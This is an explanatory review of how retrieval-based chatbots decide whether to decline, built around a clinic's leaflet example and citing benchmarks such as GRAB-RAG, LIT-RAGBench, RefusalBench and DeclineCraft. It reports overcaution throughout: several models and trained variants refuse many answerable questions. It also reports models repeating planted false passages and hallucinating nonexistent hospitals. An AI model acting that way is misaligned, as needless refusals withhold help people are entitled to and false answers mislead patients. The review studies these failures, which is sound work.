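With the explicit rule, the models answered 41.6% of the misleading questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error, about 3% were correct, and the remaining third contained something else. A model that repeats the planted name has followed the rule, which tells it to decline if the context does not contain enough information. The edited passage does contain enough, so the answer is faithful to the passage but false, like one taken from the clinic's ten-year-old leaflet.

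The model can apply the rule by comparing the question with the retrieved text, but detecting a false passage requires a second source, such as another passage, what the model learned in training, or a member of staff. The search won't reveal the error, because changing "six hours" to "two hours" hardly affects how well a passage matches the question.

Simple factual questions gave the worst results. With the explicit rule, the models answered 63% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions, compared with 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that in a two-step question, the altered fact often no longer fits the other step, so the passage looks inconsistent. The question about when to stop eating has only one step, so a wrong number in the leaflet would not create an inconsistency for the model to detect.

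A contradiction within the prompt is easier to detect. Hintsanen tested ten questions that each came with two conflicting sources. GPT-4o-mini answered all ten, but answered none when given a refusal rule. If the search returned the clinic's old and current leaflets together, a refusal rule might lead a capable model to point out the conflict. If it returned only the old leaflet, the model would have nothing to compare it with. Hintsanen's test was small, and its models are larger than those in GRAB-RAG.

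The two second-pass policies use the model's own knowledge for the comparison. After answering from the passages, the model answers again without them. If it declines this time, or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100, the first answer stands. Otherwise, one policy declines when the wording of the two answers differs too much. The other uses a separate small model, trained to recognise contradictions between texts, and declines if any passage contradicts the second answer.

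Both policies cut the share of misleading questions that the models answered to about 14%, but they also discarded many good answers. Of the correct answers the models gave from supportive passages under the explicit rule, comparing the answers suppressed 49.8% and checking the passages suppressed 31.0%. If 20 of the clinic's 1,000 questions retrieved a false passage and the rest retrieved good ones, comparing the answers would, at these rates, stop about six answers based on false passages and suppress about 450 answers based on good ones.

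The contradiction check suppresses this many good answers because the models answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly without passages. When a model's own answer contradicted a passage, the model's answer was usually wrong. Setiawan tested this explanation for Llama on Natural Questions by giving the check the correct answer in place of the model's guess. The share of good answers suppressed fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions answered barely changed, from 7.4% to 6.9%. Operators don't have the correct answers to most questions, and Setiawan presents both policies as diagnostic tools that are not fit for use. A clinic could, however, keep a short verified list of the facts that are most dangerous to get wrong, such as fasting times, and compare replies with it.

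### Telling the model which source to trust

A refusal rule usually begins with an instruction to rely on the documents, and the strength of that instruction matters. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2026) tested two versions on 15 systems. The strict version calls the documents the "primary source of truth" and tells the model to answer from them even if they seem mistaken. The soft version tells the model to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

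Neither version lets the model decline, so the experiment measures reliance on documents rather than refusal. For each system, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly without documents, then supplied a document edited to support a particular wrong answer. The misleading rate is the share of those questions on which the system switched to the planted answer.

Across three sets of general questions, the strict version raised the average misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. The effect also appeared on 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams:

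| Model | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, soft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Four open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters (mean) | 40.3% | 23.4% |

With the strict instruction, even the two commercial models in the table lost about one in five of their right answers when they were given a false document. With unedited documents, the strict version was not consistently more accurate. Zhou and colleagues also looked at questions that two 8-billion-parameter models got wrong on their own. When the documents were correct, the strict version did not clearly help these models reach the right answer.

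These results favour the soft version for public facts that the model has learned well. But the clinic's leaflets contain local rules that no model could have learned, and some of them may differ from common practice. If the clinic requires six hours without food and the model has learned a different figure, the soft instruction could lead it to replace the leaflet's correct figure with a wrong one. Answers also become harder to check, because staff can no longer assume that every statement comes from a leaflet. The clinic would do better to keep restricting answers to its leaflets and work on removing outdated ones.

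The phrasing of the instruction seems to matter less than what it tells the model to do. Zhou and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each version and tested them on two models with 300 questions. The gap between the strict and soft versions stayed between 7.8 and 11.6 points, and no paraphrase changed it by more than the margin of error. An operator can therefore spend less time on wording and more on deciding which sources the model may use and what it should do when those sources don't answer the question.

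### The same rule in different models

In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same instruction to answer from the supplied context and to say when it lacked the evidence. They wrote 54 answerable questions about invented companies, products and people, so that the models could not rely on knowledge from training. They created 60 unanswerable questions, mostly by removing the relevant passages, and translated the set from Japanese into English. The table combines results from both languages for seven of the models.

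| Model | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B (without thinking) | 88.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining unanswerable questions, but it also declined a quarter of the answerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B declined nearly as many answerable questions and was the worst at recognising unanswerable ones, so frequent refusals don't show that a model is declining the right questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B handled the same share of unanswerable questions correctly, but Llama 3.3 70B made more than three times as many false refusals.

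False refusals also varied with the language of the question. Given the same facts and instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 8 of the 54 answerable questions in Japanese and 20 in English. Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite pattern, declining 9 in Japanese and 4 in English. Each question is worth almost two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 8 and 20 is hard to attribute to chance. A clinic that serves patients in several languages should measure false refusals in each one.

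*RefusalBench* (2025) used a more elaborate instruction. The model had to answer or give one of six reasons for declining, such as missing information, a contradiction or an ambiguous question. The researchers had introduced a mild, moderate or severe flaw of one of these kinds into each question or its passages. A model should answer if the flaw is mild and decline if it is moderate or severe.

*RefusalBench* counts a refusal as accurate only if the model also gives the right reason, so a model can score low even if it declines when it should. On questions with a single source, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%. On questions with several documents, it fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. On the single-source set, GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it identified the right reason only 54.1% of the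 time.

If the model gives a reason for declining, an operator could match the reply to it. The clinic's chatbot could ask "Which procedure do you mean?" when the question is ambiguous and give a telephone number when the leaflets lack the answer. But if the model often picks the wrong reason, patients would get the wrong follow-up, so it is safer at first to log the reason and show every patient the same reply.

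GPT-4o's caution also led it to decline more than 60% of the answerable questions. The mild flaws probably explain part of this, since they were planted to draw refusals from oversensitive models. They are unlikely to be the only cause, because Thakur and colleagues tried RefusalBench's context-only prompt on DeclineCraft, which has no planted flaws, and models again declined many answerable questions. The heavy loss of correct answers under Peng and colleagues' strictest prompt also suggests that the flaws were not the only cause.

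Training a model to decline also leads it to decline more answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5 3B that other researchers had trained to answer only from documents and otherwise abstain. With five passages, it correctly abstained 89.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Two other models with similar training showed the same pattern. All three were on or near the best combinations of the two rates that ordinary models reached, so the training made them more cautious by reducing how many answerable questions they attempted.

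### Recent commercial models

The experiments on the most recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, measured trust in documents rather than refusals. Two studies did give Gemini 3 Flash permission to decline. In Do Rosario and colleagues' comparison, it answered almost every question whose answer was absent, but on DeclineCraft it correctly abstained on 71.3% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.1% of the answerable ones.

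The two studies used different search tools and reasoning settings, which could explain part of the gap. The questions also differ. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, most of the model's answers were true, so it often knew a fact that the documents lacked. DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions are about facts that, as far as its researchers could tell, the models had not learned in training.

A refusal rule may therefore fail most often when the model can produce a plausible answer from its training data. That is a concern for the clinic, because models are trained on a lot of general advice about gastroscopies. The clinic's test set should include questions that its leaflets don't answer but general knowledge could, such as whether patients may drive after sedation, as well as questions about purely local matters.

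### Details of the wording

A model may take the rule "Decline if the extracts do not state the answer" too literally. For example, a patient with a two o'clock appointment may ask whether breakfast at nine is allowed. No leaflet states the answer, but it follows from the six-hour limit. Itai and colleagues saw smaller models refuse when the answer required a short inference, such as working out a company's rank in 2024 from its rank in 2025 and the number of places it had risen. "Enough information to work out the answer" describes the intended test better, although none of these experiments compared the two phrases.

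Rewording the rule cannot fix some false refusals. When Itai and colleagues split large tables across several passages and shuffled the pieces, models often declined to answer even though all the rows were present and each piece repeated the column headings. The clinic should keep a fasting timetable in one passage, if it can, before softening the rule to recover those answers.

A rule that tells the model to decline unless it is, say, 90% sure relies on an unreliable measure. When *RefusalBench* tested stated confidence, models reported the maximum in more than 73% of their replies, but only 40% to 69% of replies were right. Consistent with this, Moon found that raising a stated threshold hardly changed the number of refusals. A condition about the retrieved passages at least refers to text the model can read in its prompt.

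The rule should also specify what a refusal may contain. On DeclineCraft, some models wrote the requested sentence saying they lacked the answer, then claimed that the item in the question did not exist. The clinic could tell its chatbot to give the telephone number and add nothing else. To discourage premise denials, the rule could also include a sentence such as "The clinic may offer procedures that these extracts do not mention". Thakur and colleagues did not warn their models that the game might contain newer items, and they note that the effect of such a warning is untested.

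## Adding a check that decides whether to answer

With a refusal rule, the model that writes the answer also decides whether to decline. Selective answering instead uses separate software to score each question, and the chatbot answers only if the score reaches a threshold. The score can be based on the search results, the passages or a draft answer that the patient hasn't seen yet. An operator can make the chatbot more or less cautious by changing the threshold, even with a commercial model.

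### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, raises accuracy on the questions the chatbot still answers. *The Magnitude Mirage* plotted curves of this accuracy against coverage across all thresholds on BRIGHT for 11 search methods, using the gap between the search scores of the first and 25th documents as the score. GPT-4o judged Qwen3.6-27B's answers. The second column is the paper's average over the search methods, and the third is derived from the second.

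| Questions answered | Accuracy among all answered | Accuracy among those added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 74.1% | 74% |
| Top 25% | 71.0% | 69% |
| Top 50% | 68.8% | 67% |
| All | 63.5% | 58% |

At half coverage, 34.4 of every 100 questions get a right answer, and at full coverage 63.5 do. The 50 questions answered only at full coverage therefore add 29.1 right answers, an accuracy of 58%.

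The third column shows where to stop answering, because an answer raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, the break-even confidence is 50%, so the chatbot should answer everything. At λ = 1.5, it is 60%, so the chatbot should answer only the top half. The overall accuracy of 63.5% is above that threshold, so an operator who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that every question was worth answering. At λ = 4, the break-even confidence is 80%, which none of the groups reaches, so declining every question would score best.

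An uninformative score would leave accuracy at 63.5% at every level of coverage, while a perfect one would keep it at 100% until coverage reached 63.5%. The usual measure of a score's quality is the AUROC. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

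### Rating whether the passages are sufficient

Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater of sufficient context. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question and the passages, and prompted it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, work through them and output 1 or 0. They tested the rater on 115 difficult, human-labeled cases, many with sources that contained little information.

The rater matched 93.0% of the labels with one worked example in the prompt and 87.0% without it. With the example, its eight errors were split evenly between the two kinds. Because there were only 115 cases, the true rate behind the 93% could be from about 87% to 96%.

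*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) reports a lower figure on a harder test, which used the same prompt on GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model. The test used pairs of cases from six datasets. In each pair, one case had enough evidence and the other narrowly lacked it, for example because a related distractor had replaced a needed passage. The rater scored 0.784, the share of pairs ranked correctly, with ties counting half. For a rater that outputs only 1 or 0, this equals its average accuracy on the two sides, about 78%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same prompt scored 0.540, barely above chance.

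Their own rater, RINSE, has three small components and scored 0.837. The first checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, and the second checks whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer. The third uses the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after it processes up to five passages together. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor and runs before the chatbot writes anything.

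Despite its better ranking, RINSE still blocked many supported answers when Chen, Hua and Xiao used it as a gate for 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. All the models had already been told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. With the gate, they answered 51.1% of questions with insufficient passages, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of questions with sufficient passages, down from 86.1%. If a tenth of 1,000 questions had insufficient passages, the gate would stop about 12 unsupported answers and 70 supported ones. Even if all the unsupported answers were wrong and all the supported ones right, the gate would be worth using only at λ above about 5.6. A different threshold would give a different balance.

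The same paper shows that a test can make a rater look better than it is. On one dataset, just counting the passages scored 0.891. When the clinic deletes a passage to make a question unanswerable, it should put another in its place so that the rater can't identify unanswerable questions by their shorter prompts.

### Why the rating should not decide alone

Joren and colleagues advise against declining every time the rater outputs 0, because the best models they tested correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose context the rater had marked insufficient.

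The researchers sorted these cases by type. Some questions are yes-or-no, so a guess is right half the time, and others have only a few possible answers. Sometimes the passages supply one of the facts needed and the model knows the rest, or the model correctly guesses what an ambiguous question means. In other cases, the rater or the judge made a mistake. They believe that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers.

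On their human-labelled cases, the rate of correct answers was much lower. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 9.6% of the questions with insufficient context correctly, and GPT-4o answered 23.1%. Rating errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. At the error rate in the 115 cases, about 8% of the contexts marked insufficient would really be sufficient, which could add at most eight points to the rate of correct answers. The type of question probably matters more. GPT-4o answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents, but no model could answer questions about a clinic's local rules that way.

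The effect of the strict policy therefore depends on the model. Of the 52 human-labelled questions with insufficient context, GPT-4o answered 12 correctly and 8 wrongly and declined the rest. Refusing all 52 would be worthwhile only if λ exceeded 12/8, or 1.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 5 correctly and 21 wrongly, so refusing would be worthwhile at any λ above about 0.24. These counts are small, and the thresholds hold only if the rater is perfect. A clinic that treats every unsupported answer as a confabulation, even a true one, would not count the 12 or 5 correct answers as losses.

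A sufficiency rating also cannot detect when a model misreads good passages. On the human-labelled questions with sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong 14.3% of the time, GPT-4o 12.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.2%.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rating with the model's confidence in its own answer. For an open model, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct, which gives a measure called P(True). This would be expensive with a commercial model, so there they asked for its two likeliest answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression then combines the two signals. Written for the chance that an answer is right, it has the form

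P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × rating)),

where the rating is 1 or 0 and the program fits a, b and c to questions with known outcomes. Suppose the clinic's fit gives a = −1, b = 3 and c = 1.5.

| | Passages rated sufficient | Passages rated insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 | 96% | 85% |
| Confidence 0.5 | 88% | 62% |

At λ = 9, the chatbot needs 90% confidence to answer, so it answers only in the top left case. At λ = 4, it needs 80% confidence and declines only in the bottom right case. The strict policy would decline both cases on the right.

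At most levels of coverage, adding the rating raised accuracy among answered questions by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA at low coverage. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on the same dataset at about 70% coverage. For Gemma on MuSiQue, where it answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the regression gave the rating a weight of zero.

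The rater behind these gains was FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that matched 87.8% of the human labels and is cheaper than the rater that reached 93%. FLAMe reads 1,600 tokens at a time and rates the whole context sufficient if any single piece is, so it can miss an answer split between two pieces. The FLAMe prompt printed in the paper has its definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" swapped, so anyone copying it should correct them.

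### Scores from the search

Search scores need no extra computation, because the search has already produced them. *The Magnitude Mirage* reports that many systems apply a fixed cut-off to the similarity score, and tests whether the top score, s₁, predicts that at least one of the first 25 documents is relevant. On BRIGHT, the AUROC of the top score was between 0.52 and 0.61 for all 11 search methods. Distractors such as the colonoscopy leaflet can also score highly.

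The gap, s₁ − s₂₅, works better because it measures whether the top passage scores well above the others. Suppose the top score is 0.82 for both the fasting question and the iron question. If the 25th passage scores 0.55 for fasting and 0.76 for iron, only the fasting question has a passage that is clearly closer than the rest. On four datasets of simpler questions, using the gap raised one embedding model's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.72. On BRIGHT, the gap's AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.65. The standard deviation of the scores did about as well as the gap, so the exact formula matters little.

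Answer accuracy shows similar differences. It was 63.5% with no threshold, 65.8% when the chatbot answered only the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, and 74.1% when it used the gap instead. For one embedding model, answers were less likely to be right when the top score was high.

An operator who merges keyword and embedding results needs to take the scores for this check before the merge. A common method, used by Thakur and colleagues, adds 1/(60 + rank) from each list. The merged score depends only on rank, so it doesn't show how closely the best passage matched the query.

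### Agreement among repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The program samples several answers at a temperature above zero and groups those that mean the same. With p as the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p.

If 17 of 20 answers to the fasting question give six hours and three give eight, H is 0.42. H ranges from 0, when all 20 answers agree, to ln 20, or about 3, when all 20 differ. The chatbot declines to answer when H is too high.

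*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that, for one model, the measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 on five question sets, compared with 0.57 to 0.79 for P(True).

Unsupported answers that never vary, such as the iron advice, still pass this check. Chen, Hua and Xiao tested this kind of failure with invented news stories, which no model could have learned in training. Semantic entropy from a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.505 at telling sufficient from insufficient passages, and P(True) scored 0.520, both close to chance. Larger models might do better, but misleading passages can also produce low-entropy answers, a related problem that *LODESTAR* (2026) addresses.

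Sampling is also slow. In Chen, Hua and Xiao's timings, semantic entropy took about half a second per question, nearly 14 times as long as RINSE. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a small program that estimates the entropy from the model's internal state without drawing extra samples. This requires access to that state, which commercial services don't normally provide.

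Comparing the draft with the passages is a more direct test of support. *SURE-RAG* (2026) pairs a draft answer with each passage and has a small model estimate whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The program combines these estimates and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and disagreement. The chatbot answers only if the combined verdict is "supported" and the score reaches a threshold. Such a check could stop the iron advice if the small model detects that the colonoscopy leaflet is about another procedure.

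### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on past questions may fail on new ones. Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the error rate has a proven limit. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that removes doubtful claims from a reply instead of withholding the whole reply.

The operator collects n calibration questions and has every claim in the chatbot's replies scored and labelled true or false. For each question, the program finds the lowest score cut-off that leaves only true claims. It sorts these n cut-offs from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the operator will accept and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

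With 99 questions and α = 10%, this is the 90th cut-off. The guarantee holds because a new question's own cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th, in which case every claim left in the reply is true. By the same formula, 99 questions are too few to guarantee an error rate below 1%.

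The argument requires exchangeability, meaning the old and new questions could swap places without changing the probabilities. New leaflets, a different mix of patients or a change to k can all break this condition. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee was not robust to a shift in the questions or to added distractors. In their basic setup, they also assumed that the model always received enough material to answer, so it does not cover cases where the sources contain too little.

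Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over questions, not to any particular reply. A reply also counts as correct if the filter has removed every claim from it. If a quarter of the replies are empty at α = 10%, up to 13% of the others may contain a false claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that strict settings often left little useful content. Deleting single claims can also mislead a patient, for example if the filter keeps "you may drink water until two hours before" but removes the limit on food.

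It would be safer for the clinic's chatbot to either give a whole answer or refuse. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes this variant, in which the chatbot declines when its confidence is below a cut-off chosen to keep the error rate under α. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers and kept errors within the limit, but its tests supplied no documents. Refusals count as correct here too. An ordinary threshold tuned on held-out questions, as in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), does not guarantee a limit on errors, but the clinic can still measure its error rate on fresh questions.

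The scoring model can be small. In tests by Chen, Chen and colleagues, small models trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or outperformed language models asked for a confidence score, while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Training a model to decline

An operator who runs an open model can also train it to refuse. Joren and colleagues tried a simple form of this by training Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with passages, after changing 400 of the answers to "I don't know". In one version, they changed answers only where the context was insufficient.

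Training on that version made the model refuse less often. On MuSiQue, the untrained model declined 11.8% of questions and answered 59.4% wrongly. After training, it declined 2.2% and answered 74.8% wrongly. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA. A model trained without any "I don't know" answers never declined, so the 400 "I don't know" examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the habit of answering that the model learned from the other 1,600. The researchers also kept whichever saved copy of the model gave the most correct answers, a criterion that gives no credit for refusals.

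More elaborate training does make models refuse more often. Trust-Align trains a model on preferred and rejected replies, while Abstain-R1 rewards a model for saying "I don't know" and stating what is missing. On DeclineCraft, Trust-Align raised a 3B model's correct abstention rate from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

Thakur and colleagues describe this as moving along the trade-off rather than beyond it. For each share of answerable questions attempted, they find the highest correct abstention rate among ordinary models that attempted at least that share. These rates form a frontier, and a model moves beyond it only if it abstains correctly more often than every ordinary model that attempts at least as many answerable questions.

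None of the trained models clearly did so. Abstain-R1 3B correctly abstained 87.7% of the time and attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking had the same correct abstention rate and attempted 78.7%. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained slightly more often, at 89.3%, but the difference is within the margin of error, and no ordinary model attempted as few questions.

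Training still taught Trust-Align 3B something about which questions to decline. If its base model had reached 89.3% by withholding replies at random, it would have attempted at most 17% of the answerable questions. But Trust-Align 3B was poor at picking out the answerable questions it would get wrong. It declined 395 answerable questions, and the other models in the study averaged 65.7% accuracy on those, close to their 68.5% on all answerable questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 52.2%, against 50.3% for its base model. A good threshold that removes more than half of the questions should raise accuracy on the rest by much more than that.

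The frontier joins different models, including much larger ones, so it does not show what each model could do with another threshold or prompt. For Abstain-R1, the prompt accounts for most of the change. Its base model correctly abstained 35.7% of the time with the standard prompt and 75.7% with Abstain-R1's prompt. Training added another 12 points and lowered the attempt rate by only about three points, from 75.9% to 73.1%. That is a good tradeoff for a small model, even though it does not pass the frontier.

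The test may also be unfair to these methods. Trust-Align was trained to abstain when the documents lack the answer, while DeclineCraft lets models use their own knowledge. Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved passages. Trust-Align's training can explain only some of its refusals, because the search found the supporting passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge the evidence directly. They used questions with known supporting passages and replaced those passages with distractors in half of the training cases. The model earned 0.5 points for following the reply format and 1 more for correctly judging whether the evidence was sufficient. When the evidence was sufficient, the model could earn further points for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. A wrong judgement ended the scoring, so a lucky guess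 at the answer earned nothing extra.

The table shows the share of questions handled correctly before and after training, according to a judge model. QASPER contains questions about research papers.

| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
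| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

On QASPER, both models became much better than their untrained versions at recognising missing evidence, and they lost few correct answers. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B improved on both measures, but only by 6 and 11 questions, which could be chance. Llama instead became far less cautious there, because it had declined too often before training. Zhao and colleagues ran each test once, using questions from the same datasets as the training data.

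In the same study, Trust-Align training made Qwen3-4B refuse 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but answer only 11.5% of the answerable ones correctly, so excessive caution is not unique to DeclineCraft. GRACE's figures for unanswerable questions also include replies in which the model warns that evidence is missing and then answers from memory. The clinic would have to remove that answer before showing the reply to a patient.

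Chen, Hua and Xiao object that training teaches a model to recognise what it knows, not what the passages contain. This objection applies to methods that reward only the final answer, but not to GRACE, which rewards the model's judgement about the evidence. Their practical objections apply to all three methods. The operator has to repeat the training for every new model, later training can weaken the effect, and a company that sells access to its model may not allow this kind of training. A separate check can stay in place when the model changes, although the operator should retest its threshold.

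## Counting what refusals cost when the sources are thin

Refusal rules and separate checks prevent unsupported answers by leaving some questions unanswered. Even after a correct refusal, the person who asked has to look elsewhere. Published evaluations often count correct and false refusals together, which makes it hard to judge whether a cautious chatbot refuses the right questions.

### Six chatbots and 62 questions about cancer

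*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) counts both refusals and errors for six chatbots. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, each ran three of them. For each model, one chatbot answered from the Cancer Information Service, a website for the public run by Japan's National Cancer Center and written by medical professionals. Another used the top ten Google results for each question, and the third had no documents.

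The researchers asked each chatbot 62 questions in Japanese, once each. The service's website covered 31 of them. The other 31 came from common concerns on a public question-and-answer site, and the researchers confirmed that the service's website did not address them. A standard instruction told the models to use the supplied context and added, "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know".

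A reply counted as a hallucination if it named something that does not exist, gave incorrect information or made a claim without medical evidence. A claim that could cause harm counted even if it was hedged, such as the claim that eating a lot of sugar may speed up a cancer's growth. Vague but harmless replies went into a separate category.

This definition concerns truth and safety, not faithfulness to the retrieved text. For example, both Google chatbots named turkey tail as the mushroom most effective against cancer. They may have taken this from a web page, which would make the answer faithful to a bad source, but the researchers did not check the pages.

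| Sources and model | Answered, of 62 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, covered questions | Hallucinated, uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 of 22 answers | none answered |
| Service website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 2 of 30 | none answered |
| Google results, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 16 |
| Google results, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 3 of 28 | 11 of 22 |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 12 of 31 | 11 of 31 |
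| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 15 of 31 | 10 of 31 |

Without documents, neither model ever declined to answer, although the instruction allowed it. When asked for a hospital that treats bile duct cancer in a particular district of Sapporo, both models listed a hospital that does not exist. When given the service's pages, GPT-4 replied that the text contained no information about hospitals in that district.

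The Google chatbots had plentiful but thin sources. On the covered questions, 5 of their 42 answers (12%) contained hallucinations, compared with 27 of 62 (44%) without documents. On the uncovered questions, 17 of 38 answers (45%) contained hallucinations with Google results and 21 of 62 (34%) without documents, a difference that could be chance. The paper reports lower rates for the Google chatbots on the uncovered questions, 19% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5, because its denominator is all 31 questions, including those the chatbot declined. Google results therefore made hallucinations much less common in answers to the covered questions, but there is no sign that they did so for the uncovered ones.

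Answering more questions also brought little benefit here. GPT-4 answered eight more questions with Google results than with the service's pages, but it produced eight more hallucinations, so it gave 22 hallucination-free answers with either source.

### Separating correct refusals from false ones

When given the service's pages, GPT-4 correctly declined all 31 questions that the pages didn't cover, but it also made nine false refusals, declining 29% of the questions they did cover. GPT-3.5 also declined all 31 uncovered questions, but only one covered question.

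Coverage of 22 in 62 is low partly because the researchers deliberately chose half the questions from outside the website. If only a tenth of real questions fell outside it, the same behaviour would give coverage of about 64% for GPT-4 and about 87% for GPT-3.5.

Nishisako and colleagues suggest that faulty retrieval or the way they stored the pages may explain the false refusals. But both models used the same stored pages, and GPT-3.5 answered at least eight of the nine questions that GPT-4 declined. If the search returned the same text to both, the models must have differed in how they read it or in how readily they filled gaps from their training.

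As with the answers that the explicit rule suppressed in GRAB-RAG, whether GPT-4's extra caution was worthwhile depends on the penalty weight λ. Counting every answer without a hallucination as usable, even a vague one, GPT-4 scores 22 and GPT-3.5 scores 28 − 2λ. GPT-4 does better if

22 > 28 − 2λ, or λ > 3.

One hallucination therefore has to cost more than three usable answers. For cancer treatment, many people would accept that price.

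The evidence that GPT-4 hallucinates less is weak, because finding no hallucinations in 22 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. If both models hallucinated at the same rate when they answered, both of the hallucinations would still have come from GPT-3.5 about a third of the time. If GPT-4's true rate were 5%, the break-even λ would rise from 3 to about 8. The evidence that GPT-4 makes more false refusals is stronger, since a difference of nine against one on the same 31 questions would rarely arise by chance.

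Both models are also several generations old. The abstract mentions two independent reviewers, but according to the paper's stated limitations, one reviewer classified the replies and consulted a senior physician about unclear cases. The study varied the sources but not the temperature, retrieval depth or refusal rule, so it cannot show which setting would have recovered the nine lost answers.

### Legal tools that declined often and still made errors

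A narrow document collection does not always make a chatbot safe. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools and graded the replies by hand. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted a reply as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations, so the incomplete rate is higher than the refusal rate.

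LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and gave incomplete replies to 18%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20% accurately and gave incomplete replies to 62%. Yet each hallucinated on just over one question in six. When incomplete replies are excluded, nearly half of Practical Law's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

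Magesh and colleagues attribute the incomplete replies to Practical Law's documents. Practical Law searched articles by the company's own lawyers, while Lexis+ AI also searched court decisions and statutes. The cancer chatbots had a narrow collection too, but they declined every question it did not cover. The difference may arise because an article on legal practice is roughly on topic for almost any legal question, which makes it a good distractor. The two studies differ in too many other ways to test this.

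If incomplete replies score zero, Lexis+ AI scores higher than Practical Law whatever the penalty λ. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, was accurate on 42% of questions and hallucinated on a third, so Practical Law scores higher than it only if λ exceeds roughly 1.5. These are 2024 products, and the researchers included questions they expected AI tools to struggle with, so the rates do not describe today's tools or everyday use.

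### GOV.UK Chat

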